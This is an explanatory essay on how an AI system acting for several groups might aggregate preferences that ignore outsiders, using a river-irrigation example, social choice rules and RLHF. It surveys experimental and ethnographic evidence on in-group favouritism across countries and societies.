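# Aggregating the values of groups whose moral concern stops at the in-group

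## What is the problem?

People tend to care more about members of their own group than about strangers, and some give strangers no weight at all. An AI system that acts for many people has to combine their wishes into one decision, so its designers need a way to handle wishes that disregard outsiders. This problem belongs to social choice theory, the study of how individual votes, preferences or judgements combine into collective decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field to eighteenth-century France, where Condorcet and Borda defended rival ways of counting votes.

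Suppose farming towns near the source and mouth of a river install an AI assistant to run the sluice gates and tell it to follow their combined wishes. The upstream towns want to irrigate all their fields, while the downstream towns want the water left in the river until it reaches them. Each group ignores the other's harvest when deciding what it wants, though neither wishes the other harm. Even if the assistant knew everyone's wishes perfectly, it might not know how to run the gates, because there are many ways to combine the wishes.

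The hydrology in the example is realistic. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025) models irrigation in the Amu Darya basin in Central Asia, where upstream farmers have easier access to the water, and heavy withdrawals leave less for the farmers below and fewer fish in the lake downstream. The assistant is partly realistic. *WaterCopilot* (Vickneswaran, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for the Limpopo basin, which Botswana, Mozambique, South Africa and Zimbabwe share. It uses policy documents and live databases to answer questions about rainfall, reservoir levels and irrigation. The assistant in the example also divides the water, which is still a job for people.

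### Measuring concern for outsiders

A person's in-group is everyone they count as one of their own, and the out-group is everyone else. Everett, Faber and colleagues (2015), in *Economic games and social neuroscience methods can help elucidate the psychology*, describe parochial altruism as extra cooperation within a group and a tendency to reject, disparage or even harm outsiders. The term also fits people who make sacrifices for their own group and are indifferent to everyone else. Their altruism is genuine but limited to the in-group. For example, an upstream farmer may give up a weekend to mend a neighbour's ditch but would not give up an hour for a farmer downstream.

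The outsider weight, λ (lambda), is how much a person values an outsider's gain relative to an equal gain for a group member. A person with λ = 1 is impartial, one with λ = 0 has no moral concern for outsiders, and one with λ below 0 is hostile to them.

In a simplified basin of 100 people, 60 Northerners live upstream and 40 Southerners live downstream. A proposed canal would bring each Northerner a benefit of 1 and impose a loss of 2 on each Southerner, so the North would gain 60 and the South would lose 80. A Northerner who gives each Northerner a weight of 1 and each Southerner a weight of λ values the canal at 60 − 80λ. An impartial Northerner (λ = 1) values it at −20 and has reason to oppose it, while one whose concern stops at the North (λ = 0) values it at 60. Moderate concern for the South doesn't change the vote, since the canal is still worth 20 at λ = 0.5 and Northerners oppose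 it only when λ rises above 0.75. At λ = −0.5 its value rises to 100, because Northerners then count the Southerners' losses as a benefit.

### Indifference, exclusion and malice

So far both groups have a say and each discounts the other. A Southerner's harvest may matter to nobody upstream, but it matters to the Southerner, who has a say. If the assistant adds up only what each person stands to gain or lose, it counts each interest once, through the person who holds it, and λ drops out. Problems arise when the larger group can outvote the smaller one, or when the assistant also counts what people want for others.

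Fishing families also live on the lake, but nobody thought to consult them. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the word "standing" for inclusion in the group whose views go into the decision. People without standing depend entirely on the concern of people who have it. If the towns give outsiders no weight, the lake can dry up without an objection from anyone consulted. Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns how to drive from its occupants. Driving fast suits the occupants, but the rest of the world bears the pollution. Baum cites a finding that a car's programming can change its energy efficiency per mile by 13%.

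The same gap exists for chatbots. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, start from everyone an AI system affects and observe that developers have mostly taken feedback from people recruited through services such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. A better sample would help, but someone still has to decide whom it should represent, and a vote can't settle that unless someone has already decided who votes. Baum points out that women in the United States first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

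Malice poses a different problem from indifference. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, notes that people sometimes want to harm others or watch them fail. Suppose a new well would help the Southerners and cost the Northerners nothing. Indifferent Northerners have no reason to object, but hostile ones do, so fewer bargains leave one side better off and the other no worse off. Pure hostility seems to be rarer than indifference. Everett and colleagues report that hatred of an out-group typically shows up as a failure to help rather than as active harm. This is more reassuring for the Southerners, who have a vote, than for the fishing families, who have no say and can be ruined by a failure to help.

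### Welfare, preferences and moral judgements

"What people want" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to their welfare, their preferences or their moral judgements. A person's welfare is how well their own life goes. Their all-things-considered preferences rank outcomes by everything they care about, including their children, their town and their grudges. Some of these preferences are personal, about what happens to oneself, and others are external, about what other people get or do. A moral judgement is a view about what ought to happen, whether or not the person would like it.

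Adding up welfare gives the canal a total of 60 − 80 = −20, so the assistant should turn it down. Adding up all-things-considered preferences, with λ at 0 on both sides, reverses the result. Each of the 60 Northerners values the canal at 60, for a subtotal of 3,600, and each of the 40 Southerners values it at −80, for a subtotal of −3,200. The total is +400, so the canal goes ahead. The welfare effects are the same in both sums, but the second counts each Northerner's gain 60 times, once for every Northerner who cares about it, and each Southerner's loss only 40 times.

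Moral judgements may give yet another result. *Von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice* (Heath, 1988) sets out the economist John Harsanyi's view that people have both everyday and moral preferences. Their everyday preferences may favour themselves and those close to them, while their moral preferences come from a serious attempt to give everyone's interests equal weight. Harsanyi's test is to imagine having an equal chance of being anyone in the society. Someone who judges the canal this way imagines a 60% chance of gaining 1 and a 40% chance of losing 2, an average loss of 0.2. If all 100 people judged this way, they would all reject the canal.

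But they might not judge this way. A Northerner can sincerely believe that a town owes its water to its own children first, and many people think duties to their own are real duties. Asking for moral judgements may filter out some selfishness without extending people's concern beyond their group. Better information might not extend it either. Gabriel, following Hume, points out that a fully informed and instrumentally rational person can still want to harm others. Gabriel sees more promise in looking at people's interests, reasoning that an AI system that respects everyone's interests is less likely to harm other people, but we would still have to decide how to trade one person's interests against another's.

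Even one person can give conflicting evidence of their values. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that learned from a questionnaire would save fuel.

### Adding, voting and vetoing

An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking or choice. The simplest rule is to add up how much each option is worth to each person and choose the option with the highest total. This total can reflect that the canal hurts a Southerner more than it helps a Northerner. But adding requires a common scale for different people's gains and losses, and Heath reports that economists widely believe no such scale exists.

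Majority rule needs no scale because it only counts votes. If λ is 0, the canal wins by 60 votes to 40, although it does more harm than good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, majority rule produces the greatest total benefit when everyone has the same amount at stake, but when stakes differ, votes would have to be weighted in proportion to them. The Southerners each have twice as much at stake, so with weighting their 40 votes count as 80 and the canal loses.

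Under a unanimity rule each person has a veto, so the Southerners can block the canal. But a veto protects whatever already exists. If the Northerners had dug the canal last year, the same rule would let any one of them block its removal. The Pareto principle is a much weaker requirement. It requires only that the rule choose an option when everyone whose preferences count prefers it. The fishing families' preferences do not count, so if everyone in the towns preferred to drain the lake, the rule would have to choose that. Most people find the principle hard to object to until they remember the families.

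With three or more options, there are more possible voting rules. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known voting methods produce three different winners from the same ballots. Someone has to choose the method, and Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that this choice is itself a moral decision. They also argue that handing moral questions to a collective procedure only moves them to where they are harder to see.

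### Where AI systems already aggregate

The most widespread case is training on human feedback. Developers show people a prompt with two possible answers and ask which is better. They use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers without drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the standard method treats disagreement between raters as noise around one correct answer. When raters want different things, fitting a single score combines their preferences as an election does. In an idealised case, the scores rank answers by the Borda rule, meaning by how often a randomly chosen rater prefers an answer to a randomly drawn alternative.

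When there are only two answers, the one most raters prefer gets the higher score. Later training can then exaggerate the majority's lead. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer that favours the canal, and the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer. Under Halpern and colleagues' formula, with optimisation strength set to 10, the trained chatbot would give the majority's answer about 98% of the time.

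In Constitutional AI, a model revises its answers using a written list of principles, the "constitution", and a model also uses the list to compare pairs of answers, which supplies training data for the reward model. Developers can write the list themselves or ask the public to help, as in the 2023 project Collective Constitutional AI. Halpern and colleagues observe that this moves the aggregation from answers to principles, and someone must still decide what to do when the principles conflict.

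Other tools draft statements on behalf of a group. Conitzer and colleagues describe a way to do this by generating many candidate texts, using a model of individual preferences to predict how each person would rate each one, and picking the winner with a voting rule. A text that delights the Northerners and appals the Southerners could come first or last, depending on the rule.

AI agents also take part in bargaining. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) distinguishes systems that advise, coach or negotiate for one party from a neutral system that has to work out and apply the interests of both sides. An agent that faithfully negotiates for the upstream towns will act on their indifference to the fishing families. A neutral mediator is freer to consider the families, but it matters how its designers measure success. *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues,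 2025) tested AI mediators in simulated negotiations and tracked how far agreement rose among the parties. In the hardest setting, a mediator with added social skills raised agreement by 10.65%, against 7.01% for a generic one. This measure covers only the negotiating parties, so it could rise just as much if they settled their dispute at the expense of the fishing families.

The river assistant is closest to a single agent with several masters. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines that agent's job as choosing the action with the largest weighted sum of the users' utilities, within limits on authority and privacy. Someone outside the system must supply the weights. Yang, Zhu and colleagues set them in advance when they tested 26 language models, for example by ranking a chief executive's orders above an engineer's, but leading models still often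 failed to keep stable priorities when users' aims conflicted. Nobody has given the river assistant any weights, and the towns would not agree on them.

### Four kinds of remedy

Some proposals filter preferences before counting them, for instance by leaving out external preferences, so that a Northerner's vote covers only what happens to that Northerner. Others keep the preferences as they are and change the voting or bargaining rule, perhaps to give the smaller group more protection. One could also add an impartiality constraint, a limit on the outcome or the procedure that holds whatever the participants prefer, so that no one counts for less because of the group they belong to. Other proposals try to change the participants themselves, hoping that reflection or contact with outsiders will raise λ.

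## How strongly do people favour their own group in experiments?

Most measurements of group bias come from simple games in which people share small sums of money with partners, knowing only which group each partner belongs to. Players usually treat insiders somewhat better than outsiders, but rarely much better. This difference is hard to convert into a value of λ because a player's choice also depends on what they expect the partner to do and on which of them already has more.

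### What the games measure

In the dictator game, one player gets some money and decides how much to give another player, who must accept. The dictator doesn't need to guess how the other player will respond, so Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015), in *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, treat a gift in this game mainly as evidence of preference. A dictator who gives more to insiders probably cares more about them.

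The prisoner's dilemma has two players who choose at the same time. In one version, each starts with 10 units, and the partner receives two units for every unit a player gives. Both finish with 20 units if both give everything, and with 10 if both keep everything. But whatever the partner does, a player earns more by keeping. Someone might give because they care about the partner, or because they expect the partner to give and want to do their share, and their choice in the game doesn't show which.

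Third-party punishment adds an onlooker to the dictator game. The onlooker sees how the dictator divides the money and can pay to reduce the dictator's share. This shows whose mistreatment a person will pay to punish, so it measures something closer to justice than to generosity.

### Groups made from almost nothing

In 1971 Tajfel, Billig, Bundy and Flament published the first experiment with what psychologists now call minimal groups, which are groups in name only. A trivial task, such as choosing between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky, determines each participant's group. Members never meet. Each divides points between other participants, identified only by code number and group, and cannot award any to themselves. People still tend to give more to their own group. Some try to maximise their group's lead over the other, even if their own group then gets fewer points than it could have.

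In *Group Identity and Social Preferences*, Chen and Li (2008) repeated the exercise with real money at the University of Michigan. They sorted participants by taste in paintings and let each group chat online for ten minutes about who had painted what. Each participant then divided 200 to 400 tokens between two other people. Participants split the tokens almost equally when both recipients came from the same group, whichever group it was. When one recipient came from each group, they gave about two-thirds to the member of their own group.

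This bias is easy to produce but not automatic. Chen and Li report that Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini found no difference in cooperation between minimal groups when the players' own money was at stake, but a clear difference once they made the groups more prominent. Pechar and Kranton (2017), in *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, reviewed experiments going back to 1970 and found the strongest evidence for the effect of priming norms, which means reminding participants of some standard of behaviour before they choose. So part of the bias may be a guess about what the situation calls for. When an experimenter divides people into a Klee group and a Kandinsky group and then asks them to allocate points, they could reasonably suppose that they are meant to favour their own group.

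### Across experiments and countries

*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) pooled 212 experiments on cooperation and found a small to medium bias towards insiders. Researchers usually express such effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (2021) reports the broadest single experiment. Romano, Sutter and colleagues recruited 18,411 people online, in samples representative for age, gender and income. Each person played twelve rounds of the prisoner's dilemma described above, with a new partner each time. The partner could be a compatriot, someone from one of 16 other nations or someone of unstated nationality. People gave more to compatriots, with an average d of 0.22. If gifts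 followed two bell curves of the same width, a random gift to a compatriot would be larger than a random gift to anyone else about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

Most of these decisions involved imaginary money, but Romano and colleagues paid a random subset of participants in Brazil, India and Poland, and payment made no detectable difference to the bias. The average also combines decisions about foreigners with decisions about partners of unstated nationality, so it doesn't isolate how players treated people they knew to be foreign.

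The bias was statistically significant in 39 of the 42 nations and positive in the other three. National estimates ran from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela, but much of that range could be sampling error. Romano and colleagues put the standard deviation of the bias at 0.13 between nations and 1.25 within them. Squaring these to get variances implies that only about 1% of the variation lies between countries. Some of the variation within countries must be noise, since twelve decisions are too few to measure a person's bias precisely, but it would take a great deal of noise to account for a gap that large. Rule of law, religiosity and exposure to disease did not predict which nations were more parochial. People's general generosity, however, did vary between countries.

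Kranton and Sanders (2017), in *Groupy versus Non-Groupy Social Preferences*, also point to differences between individuals. They argue that a person's propensity to be "groupy" may explain bias better than the history or nature of the groups. Someone who favours fellow members of a "Klee" group may tend to favour fellow members of any group they belong to.

A newer experiment suggests a larger effect. *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* tracked participants' eye movements as they chose, and found that the odds of a prosocial choice were 4.57 times as high towards insiders as towards outsiders. At that ratio, a person who helped outsiders half the time would help insiders about 82% of the time. The bias again appeared in every country, but its size differed substantially, whereas Romano and colleagues found little variation. They note that earlier studies of less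 industrialised societies also found more variation, and suggest that the type of game may matter. Surveys and fieldwork, covered in the next section, are better evidence of how much societies differ.

### Favouring insiders or harming outsiders

People may treat insiders better than outsiders out of warmth towards insiders or hostility towards outsiders, and in most games the two look identical. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008) designed a game that separates them. In the version that Everett and colleagues describe, two groups of three play, and each player can keep 2 units or put them into one of two pools. The within-group pool gives 1 unit to every member of the player's own group, including the player, and does not affect the other group. The between-group pool gives the player's group the same benefit but also takes 1 unit from every member of the other group.

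With either pool, the contributor ends up with 1 unit less and each teammate with 1 unit more. The only difference is that the between-group pool also takes 1 unit from each of three outsiders, which the contributor values at −3λ. A player with λ above 0 should therefore prefer the within-group pool, a player with λ below 0 should prefer the between-group pool, and a player with λ equal to 0 should be indifferent.

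Players strongly preferred the harmless pool, and Halevy and colleagues later found the same preference even after conflict between the groups. This is good evidence that most people in these experiments are not hostile to the out-group, but it doesn't show that they care much about it, because even a λ of 0.01 would produce the same choice.

Another approach is to compare how people treat each group with how they treat others when there are no groups. Corr, Hargreaves Heap and colleagues (2015), in *An experiment on individual ‘parochial altruism’*, had 48 people play in red and blue groups while 62 others played the same games without groups. In one game, players invested in a common fund, and each point invested paid 0.7 points to each of the two players. In the other, a trust game, the first player's gift tripled and the second player decided how much to return. Chen and Li also ran sessions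 without groups. From choices in 24 games, they estimated how much weight players put on a partner's money, where 0.5 means weighting it equally with their own.

Silva and Mace (2014), in *Cooperation and conflict*, tested group favouritism outside the laboratory, in Belfast, where Catholics and Protestants have a long history of violence. They paid residents £5 to answer a survey, then invited them to donate it to a local Catholic school, a local Protestant school or Save the Children. They also dropped 832 stamped letters on pavements, addressed to invented charities called CatholicAID, ProtestantAID and CancerAID, and counted how many people posted.

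| Measure | Own group | No group or neutral | Other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of points invested in the common fund (Corr and colleagues) | 40.0% | 25.6% | 25.8% |
| Share given in the trust game (Corr and colleagues) | 48.6% | 39.9% | 33.7% |
| Weight on the money of a partner who has less (Chen and Li) | 0.474 | 0.427 | 0.323 |
| Residents who donated (Silva and Mace) | 76.1% | 76.6% | 51.5% |
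| Lost letters that arrived (Silva and Mace) | 62.5% | 65.3% | 53.3% |

In the common fund, outsiders got the same as ungrouped strangers, so the whole gap was extra generosity to insiders. In Michigan, about two-thirds of the gap came from putting less weight on outsiders. In Belfast all of it did, since people gave as readily to Save the Children as to their own side's school, though Save the Children is a popular cause and may not be a fair stand-in for a neutral stranger. Even so, the Michigan and Belfast results seem to weaken the usual conclusion, shared by Balliet, Wu and De Dreu and by Romano and colleagues, that group bias is love for insiders rather than dislike of outsiders. Romano and colleagues concede that the prisoner's dilemma is a poor test of a wish to harm, because it gives players no way to do harm.

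None of these outsiders did especially badly. Half of the Belfast residents who could give to the other side's school did so.

### Whom people protect

Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr (2006) ran the third-party punishment game with two indigenous groups in Papua New Guinea that were not enemies. According to *Beware of the Others?* (2006), a blog post about the study, the dictator got 10 kina, a good day's wages, and could share it with a recipient. The onlooker got 5 kina and could spend up to 2 on punishment, and each kina spent took 3 from the dictator. In some games all three players came from the same group, and in others only two did.

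Onlookers punished stingy dictators in every arrangement, and punished more as the split became more unequal. They punished most when an outsider had given too little to a member of the onlooker's own group, and slightly less when all three players came from the same group. They punished much less when the victim was an outsider, whichever group the dictator belonged to. Dictators anticipated this, and were less likely to share equally when the onlooker came from their own group.

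So the victim's group mattered a good deal, and outsiders got some protection, but less than members of the group did. Protecting outsiders less is different from being less generous to them. A Northerner might be willing to help a Southerner in person and still not object much when another Northerner cheats him.

Later work has not settled how punishment depends on the offender's group. *The impact of group membership on punishment versus partner rejection* reports that people punished outsiders more than neutral individuals, with no significant difference between neutral individuals and insiders, which points to harshness toward outsiders rather than leniency toward insiders. But almost nobody punished anyone when outcomes were equal, which may have hidden some leniency. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* notes that in several experiments outside the standard third-party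 design, players instead punished insiders more. Mendoza and colleagues, whose work Everett and colleagues review, found this among people who had received an unfair offer, and attributed it to their expecting better from their own group. In *The effect of punishment on cooperation in a multilevel public goods game*, players who could contribute to a local or a global fund punished insiders and outsiders at comparable levels.

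### Caring more or expecting more

Most of the evidence is hard to interpret because people expect more cooperation from insiders, so they may favour insiders without caring about them more. A Northerner may lend a pump to her Northern neighbour because she cares about him, or because she expects to borrow his ladder. She may refuse a Southerner only because she doubts he would return the pump. In that case, an AI system that inferred her values from her lending would mistake her mistrust of Southerners for indifference to them.

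Yamagishi and colleagues argued most strongly for this explanation. In one experiment, which Everett and colleagues describe, they repeated Tajfel's task, but some participants would receive a fixed payment whatever anyone else allocated. Only the participants whose earnings still depended on others' allocations favoured their own group. In another experiment, dictators gave more to insiders only when they believed that others knew which group they themselves belonged to. On this view, people help members of their group because they expect some member to help them later.

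Everett and colleagues report from the meta-analysis by Balliet, Wu and De Dreu that the effect size for in-group favouritism (d) was 0.42 in games where players' outcomes depended on one another and 0.19 in games where they did not, such as the dictator game. If the smaller figure reflects preference alone, then preference accounts for a little under half of the larger one. This estimate is rough, because the experiments had different participants and a dictator may still worry about their reputation. In a study with real university groups, Ockenfels and Werner found that dictators favoured insiders whether or not the recipient knew about the shared membership, but favoured them more when the recipient did know. One would expect this result if both preference and concern for reputation were at work.

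The evidence for the insurance theory from the 42-nation experiment is also mixed. Players expected more from compatriots, and those expectations correlated with the bias. Romano and colleagues also told players that some of their choices would appear online under a pseudonym and others would stay private. If people favour compatriots to earn a good reputation among them, the bias should shrink in private. Players gave less in private, but they gave less to everybody, and the bias stayed about the same size.

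Punishment can also reflect how people expect others to behave. *The Influence of Social Relationships on Third-Party Punishment* sets out the view that onlookers treat an offence as a sign of how the offender might treat them. An outsider who cheats an insider might cheat the onlooker next, while an insider who cheats an outsider is less of a worry. Punishing the outsider more harshly would then be partly self-defence, and would not show that the onlooker cares less about outsiders as victims.

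In games where players depend on one another, then, behaviour overstates how much people discount outsiders. The difference between mistrust and indifference matters a lot in practice, because good information or an enforceable contract can fix mistrust but not indifference.

### Does hostility come with generosity?

According to one influential theory, altruism may have needed parochialism in order to evolve. Altruism is a puzzle for evolution because altruists help others at their own expense, and so tend to leave fewer descendants than selfish neighbours who accept help and give none. Choi and Bowles (2007) proposed a solution using a computer model of early human groups.

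Each simulated person inherits two traits, one making them altruistic or selfish towards their group and the other making them tolerant or hostile towards outsiders. Within a group, altruists do worse than selfish people, and hostile people do worse than tolerant ones because they miss the gains from peaceful dealings with other groups. If nothing else happened, altruism and hostility would both die out. But groups sometimes go to war, and only people who are both altruistic and hostile will fight, because selfish people won't take the risk and tolerant people see no reason to. The group with more fighters tends to win, and its descendants take the losers' places. If wars are frequent enough, the group's gains from winning outweigh the fighters' disadvantage within it, and altruism and hostility spread together, though neither would do well alone.

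If this is how people came to be generous, the most generous members of a group might also be the most parochial. Corr and colleagues tested this by dividing the gap between what each person gave insiders and outsiders by what they gave insiders. They corrected for generosity because the raw gap makes generous people look more parochial even when everyone applies the same discount to outsiders. If everyone gave outsiders 65% of what they gave insiders, someone who gave insiders 40 points would give outsiders 26, a gap of 14, while someone who gave insiders 10 would give outsiders 6.5, a gap of only 3.5. With the correction, they found no significant link between generosity and bias, and outsiders got a roughly constant fraction of what insiders got. Agreeableness, the only personality trait that predicted generosity in general, also predicted better treatment of outsiders.

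This would be encouraging, as it suggests that people can become kinder without becoming more tribal. But only 48 people played in groups, and Corr and colleagues' estimates on all three measures pointed towards the link they were looking for, though none was statistically significant. In the 20-country eye-tracking study, prosocial people discriminated more than selfish ones. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, since the eye-tracking study compared odds of helping and did not divide by generosity to insiders. In a 2010 experiment that Corr and colleagues discuss, De Dreu found that prosocial people paid more than selfish ones into a pool that helped their own group, but no more into a pool that also hurt the other group. Generous people may favour their group more without being any keener to harm outsiders.

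The model also implies that conflict should bring out both traits at once, and some field studies seem to support this. In Burundi, people who had suffered most in the conflict between Hutus and Tutsis gave more to an anonymous member of their community. Silva and Mace object that the recipient may not have been from the donor's own side, so the gifts could have reflected general kindness rather than loyalty.

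A Belfast study measured separately how residents treated their own community and the other one. Other things equal, residents who felt least threatened by the other community had a 64% chance of donating to its school, while those who felt most threatened had a 20% chance. Similarly, 70% of letters to the other side's charity arrived from the least threatened neighbourhoods, compared with 30% of those from the most threatened. Threat made no detectable difference to how people treated their own side. Income and education explained overall generosity better than threat did.

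In December 2012 Belfast's council voted to fly the Union flag on fewer days, and months of riots followed. Silva and Mace (2015), in *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation*, returned to two neighbourhoods where they had already collected donations, once during the riots and once afterwards. Average donations fell by about £1 out of the £5 during the riots. Donations to people's own side fell by £1.23, although the theory predicts a rise. The sample was small, with 49 donation decisions before the riots and 77 during them, spread over three kinds of recipient. The fall in giving to one's own side was only marginally significant, but there is no sign of the predicted rise.

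Silva and Mace blame the assumption, in models like Choi and Bowles's, that the group always gains more from an altruist's sacrifice than the altruist loses. This makes sense when groups are fighting for survival, but less sense in a dispute about flags or school funding, where donating to the local primary school doesn't help a group defeat its rival. Even in a real war, people may fight because of conscription, pay or fear for their reputation. The Papua New Guinea results also fit the theory poorly, because if groups evolved as deadly rivals, it is hard to see why people share with outsiders at all, or pay to punish those who cheat outsiders.

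The model is about thousands of years of ancestral warfare and not about Belfast in 2013, which is a fair defence of it. But it therefore gives little reason to think that generosity and hostility must go together in people alive now. On present evidence, threat lowers λ without making people treat their own side any better.

### How large is λ?

Chen and Li come closest to measuring it. They assume that a player maximises

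w × (partner's money) + (1 − w) × (own money)

and estimate w from the choices players make. When the player has more than the partner, w is 0.474 for an insider and 0.323 for an outsider. Dividing one by the other gives a λ of 0.68. But that is a little generous, because the weight on the player's own money rises as w falls. Measured in their own money, players would give up about 90 cents to get an insider a dollar (0.474 ÷ 0.526) and about 48 cents to get an outsider a dollar (0.323 ÷ 0.677), which puts λ nearer to 0.53.

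When the player has less than the partner, the weight on an insider's money is indistinguishable from zero, and the weight on an outsider's is −0.112, so a player would pay about 10 cents to take a dollar away from a richer outsider. No single λ covers both situations, because how much people care about outsiders depends on whether the outsiders are ahead. In disputes over a river, each side often thinks the other is ahead.

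In the basin of 60 Northerners and 40 Southerners, a Northerner opposes the canal only if λ is above 0.75. The canal is worth 5.6 to each Northerner at 0.68 and 17.6 at 0.53, so the North would vote for it under either estimate. The Michigan participants had belonged to their groups for less than an hour. Real groups may well discount outsiders more, though their λ would be harder to isolate from the effects of mistrust and old grievances.

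The effect sizes from the larger studies can't fill the gap, because d doesn't measure how much people discount outsiders' gains. In the 42-nation game, a unit given away doubles, so a player who cares only about the money each side ends up with gives whenever they value the partner's money at more than half their own. If they value an insider's money at 0.9 and an outsider's at 0.55, they give everything to both and show no bias, although their λ is 0.61. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, they give everything to the insider and nothing to the outsider, although their λ is higher, at 0.82. The one-third of tokens that outsiders got in the token-splitting task can't be read as a weight either. A player who simply added up weighted gains would give every token to the insider at any λ below 1, so the outsiders' share probably reflects, in part, a sense of fairness.

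Even an accurate average λ would not be enough to predict how a society votes. If every Northerner had a λ of 0.7, all 60 would value the canal at +4 and it would pass by 60 votes to 40. If 42 of them were impartial and the other 18 cared nothing for the South, the average would still be 0.7, but the canal would lose by 82 votes to 18. The wide variation within nations, and Kranton and Sanders's distinction between groupy and non-groupy people, suggest that concern for the out-group is at least somewhat unevenly spread in real societies.

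## Where do different societies draw the boundary?

In most of the games, the experimenter tells players who belongs to which group. In everyday life people decide this for themselves, and the same person may count only their village as the in-group one week and their whole people the next.

### Groups that grow and shrink

In *The Nuer*, the anthropologist Evans-Pritchard (1940) described cattle herders in southern Sudan whose word for home, *cieng*, could mean a homestead, a village, a section of a tribe or all of Nuerland, depending on where the speaker was. He compared them to an Englishman who says in Germany that his home is England, and in London that it is Oxfordshire.

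Loyalties shifted in the same way. Leng and Nyarkwac, two sections of the Lou tribe, had a long feud but would unite when either quarrelled with a larger section, the Rumjok, as happened over water rights. All three would join forces against the other half of the tribe, and in theory the whole tribe would unite against its neighbours. One man said of a rival tribe that "when either of us is fighting a third party we combine with them".

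People's obligations also depended on distance. Men of the same village fought each other with clubs, because a spear might kill a neighbour and start a feud, but they took spears to fight another village. A killer owed the victim's family cattle if both men belonged to the same tribe, while a killing across tribes could lead to war. By this test the Eastern Gaajok and the Gaajak were two tribes, yet they considered themselves one community in relation to the Lou. A list of the groups in Nuerland based on compensation would therefore differ from one based on alliances.

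Outsiders could also become insiders. The Nuer raided the neighbouring Dinka, but a Dinka they adopted counted as a brother in dealings with other communities, even if he remained a Dinka in some rituals.

λ may not fall steadily as people get further away. Evans-Pritchard found more hostility between neighbouring villages than between tribes, because neighbours had more to do with each other and so more to fight about. He also admitted that practice was messier than principle, and one section of the Gaajok sided with a different tribe in a feud. These are facts about whom people fought beside, which is only a rough guide to whom they cared about.

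### A village of families

The American political scientist Edward Banfield described a much smaller in-group. In *The Moral Basis of a Backward Society* (1958), he argued that people in a poor southern Italian village were "amoral familists", who pursued the short-run material advantage of their nuclear family and assumed that everyone else did the same. The village had no charities or local newspaper and only one club, and villagers suspected anyone who took an interest in public affairs of acting out of self-interest. *The never-ending debate about The moral basis of a backward society* (Ferragina, 2009) reviews this evidence and half a century of objections to it.

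The second half of Banfield's definition is about what people expect, so the villagers may have been mistrustful rather than indifferent. Several critics offered similar explanations. The agricultural economist Rossi-Doria, who wrote about the same region without attacking Banfield directly, blamed insecure farm contracts and competition for tiny plots of land. Pizzorno argued that villagers had little reason to form associations when roads and hospitals depended on politicians in Rome.

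Other critics thought Banfield had overlooked ties outside the family. Pizzorno pointed to friendship, and *Il fantasma di Banfield* mentions Moss and Cappannari's complaint that he neglected godparents. Colombis went back to the questionnaires and noticed that 15 of 28 villagers preferred a man who cheats on his wife to a man who steals. One would expect amoral familists to prefer the thief, since theft hurts strangers and adultery hurts the family. Colombis also doubted Banfield's idea that growing up in extended families teaches people to cooperate more widely, since they might just put the extended family first.

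Banfield replied that one critic had misunderstood him, and his book says it aims to outline a theory rather than prove one. The book is reasonable evidence that the villagers rarely acted together, but weak evidence that their λ was 0.

### Dealing with outsiders

In *Risk buffering and resource access shape valuation of out-group strangers*, Pisor and Gurven (2016) showed photographs of six strangers to 150 adults from three farming populations in lowland Bolivia. Three of the strangers were from the participant's own group and three were from another ethnic or religious group. Each participant received 21 bolivianos, a third of a day's wage, to divide among the strangers and themselves. On average, participants gave away 74% of the money, giving 14% to each insider and 10% to each outsider.

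The strangers would learn who had sent the money unless the giver chose to stay anonymous, so a gift could start a useful friendship. Outsiders can help when a flood or a bad harvest hits everyone at home. Pisor and Gurven therefore expected people with less access to goods from elsewhere to be more generous to outsiders, and found some support for this. People who felt poorer than their neighbours gave outsiders slightly more, though the result was statistically weak. People who had lived in more places also gave outsiders more, while those who had recently been ill gave them less. Negative stereotypes about the other group made no detectable difference. The third of participants who chose to stay anonymous gave about as much as the rest, which suggests that the hope of making a friend was not the only reason people gave.

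*Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism* (2025) compares Afrocolombian and Emberá residents in Colombia. It reports that parochial altruism varied a good deal between communities and, where it appeared, seemed to come from different beliefs about which group was poorer. Someone who gives less to outsiders because they seem better off may be impartial.

A person can also feel differently about different out-groups. *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* reports five studies of 1,121 people from groups in real conflicts, in which parochialism varied from one out-group to another. A Northerner might have a λ of 0.8 for the fishing families and −0.2 for the Southerners, so a single number for "outsiders" would describe neither attitude.

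Glowacki (2024), in *The evolution of peace*, notes that individuals from groups at war often keep trading and exchanging information. Lasting, mutually beneficial relationships between separate groups are very rare in other animals. Even bonobos, which have a reputation for friendliness, were physically aggressive in 34% of 92 encounters between groups at one reserve.

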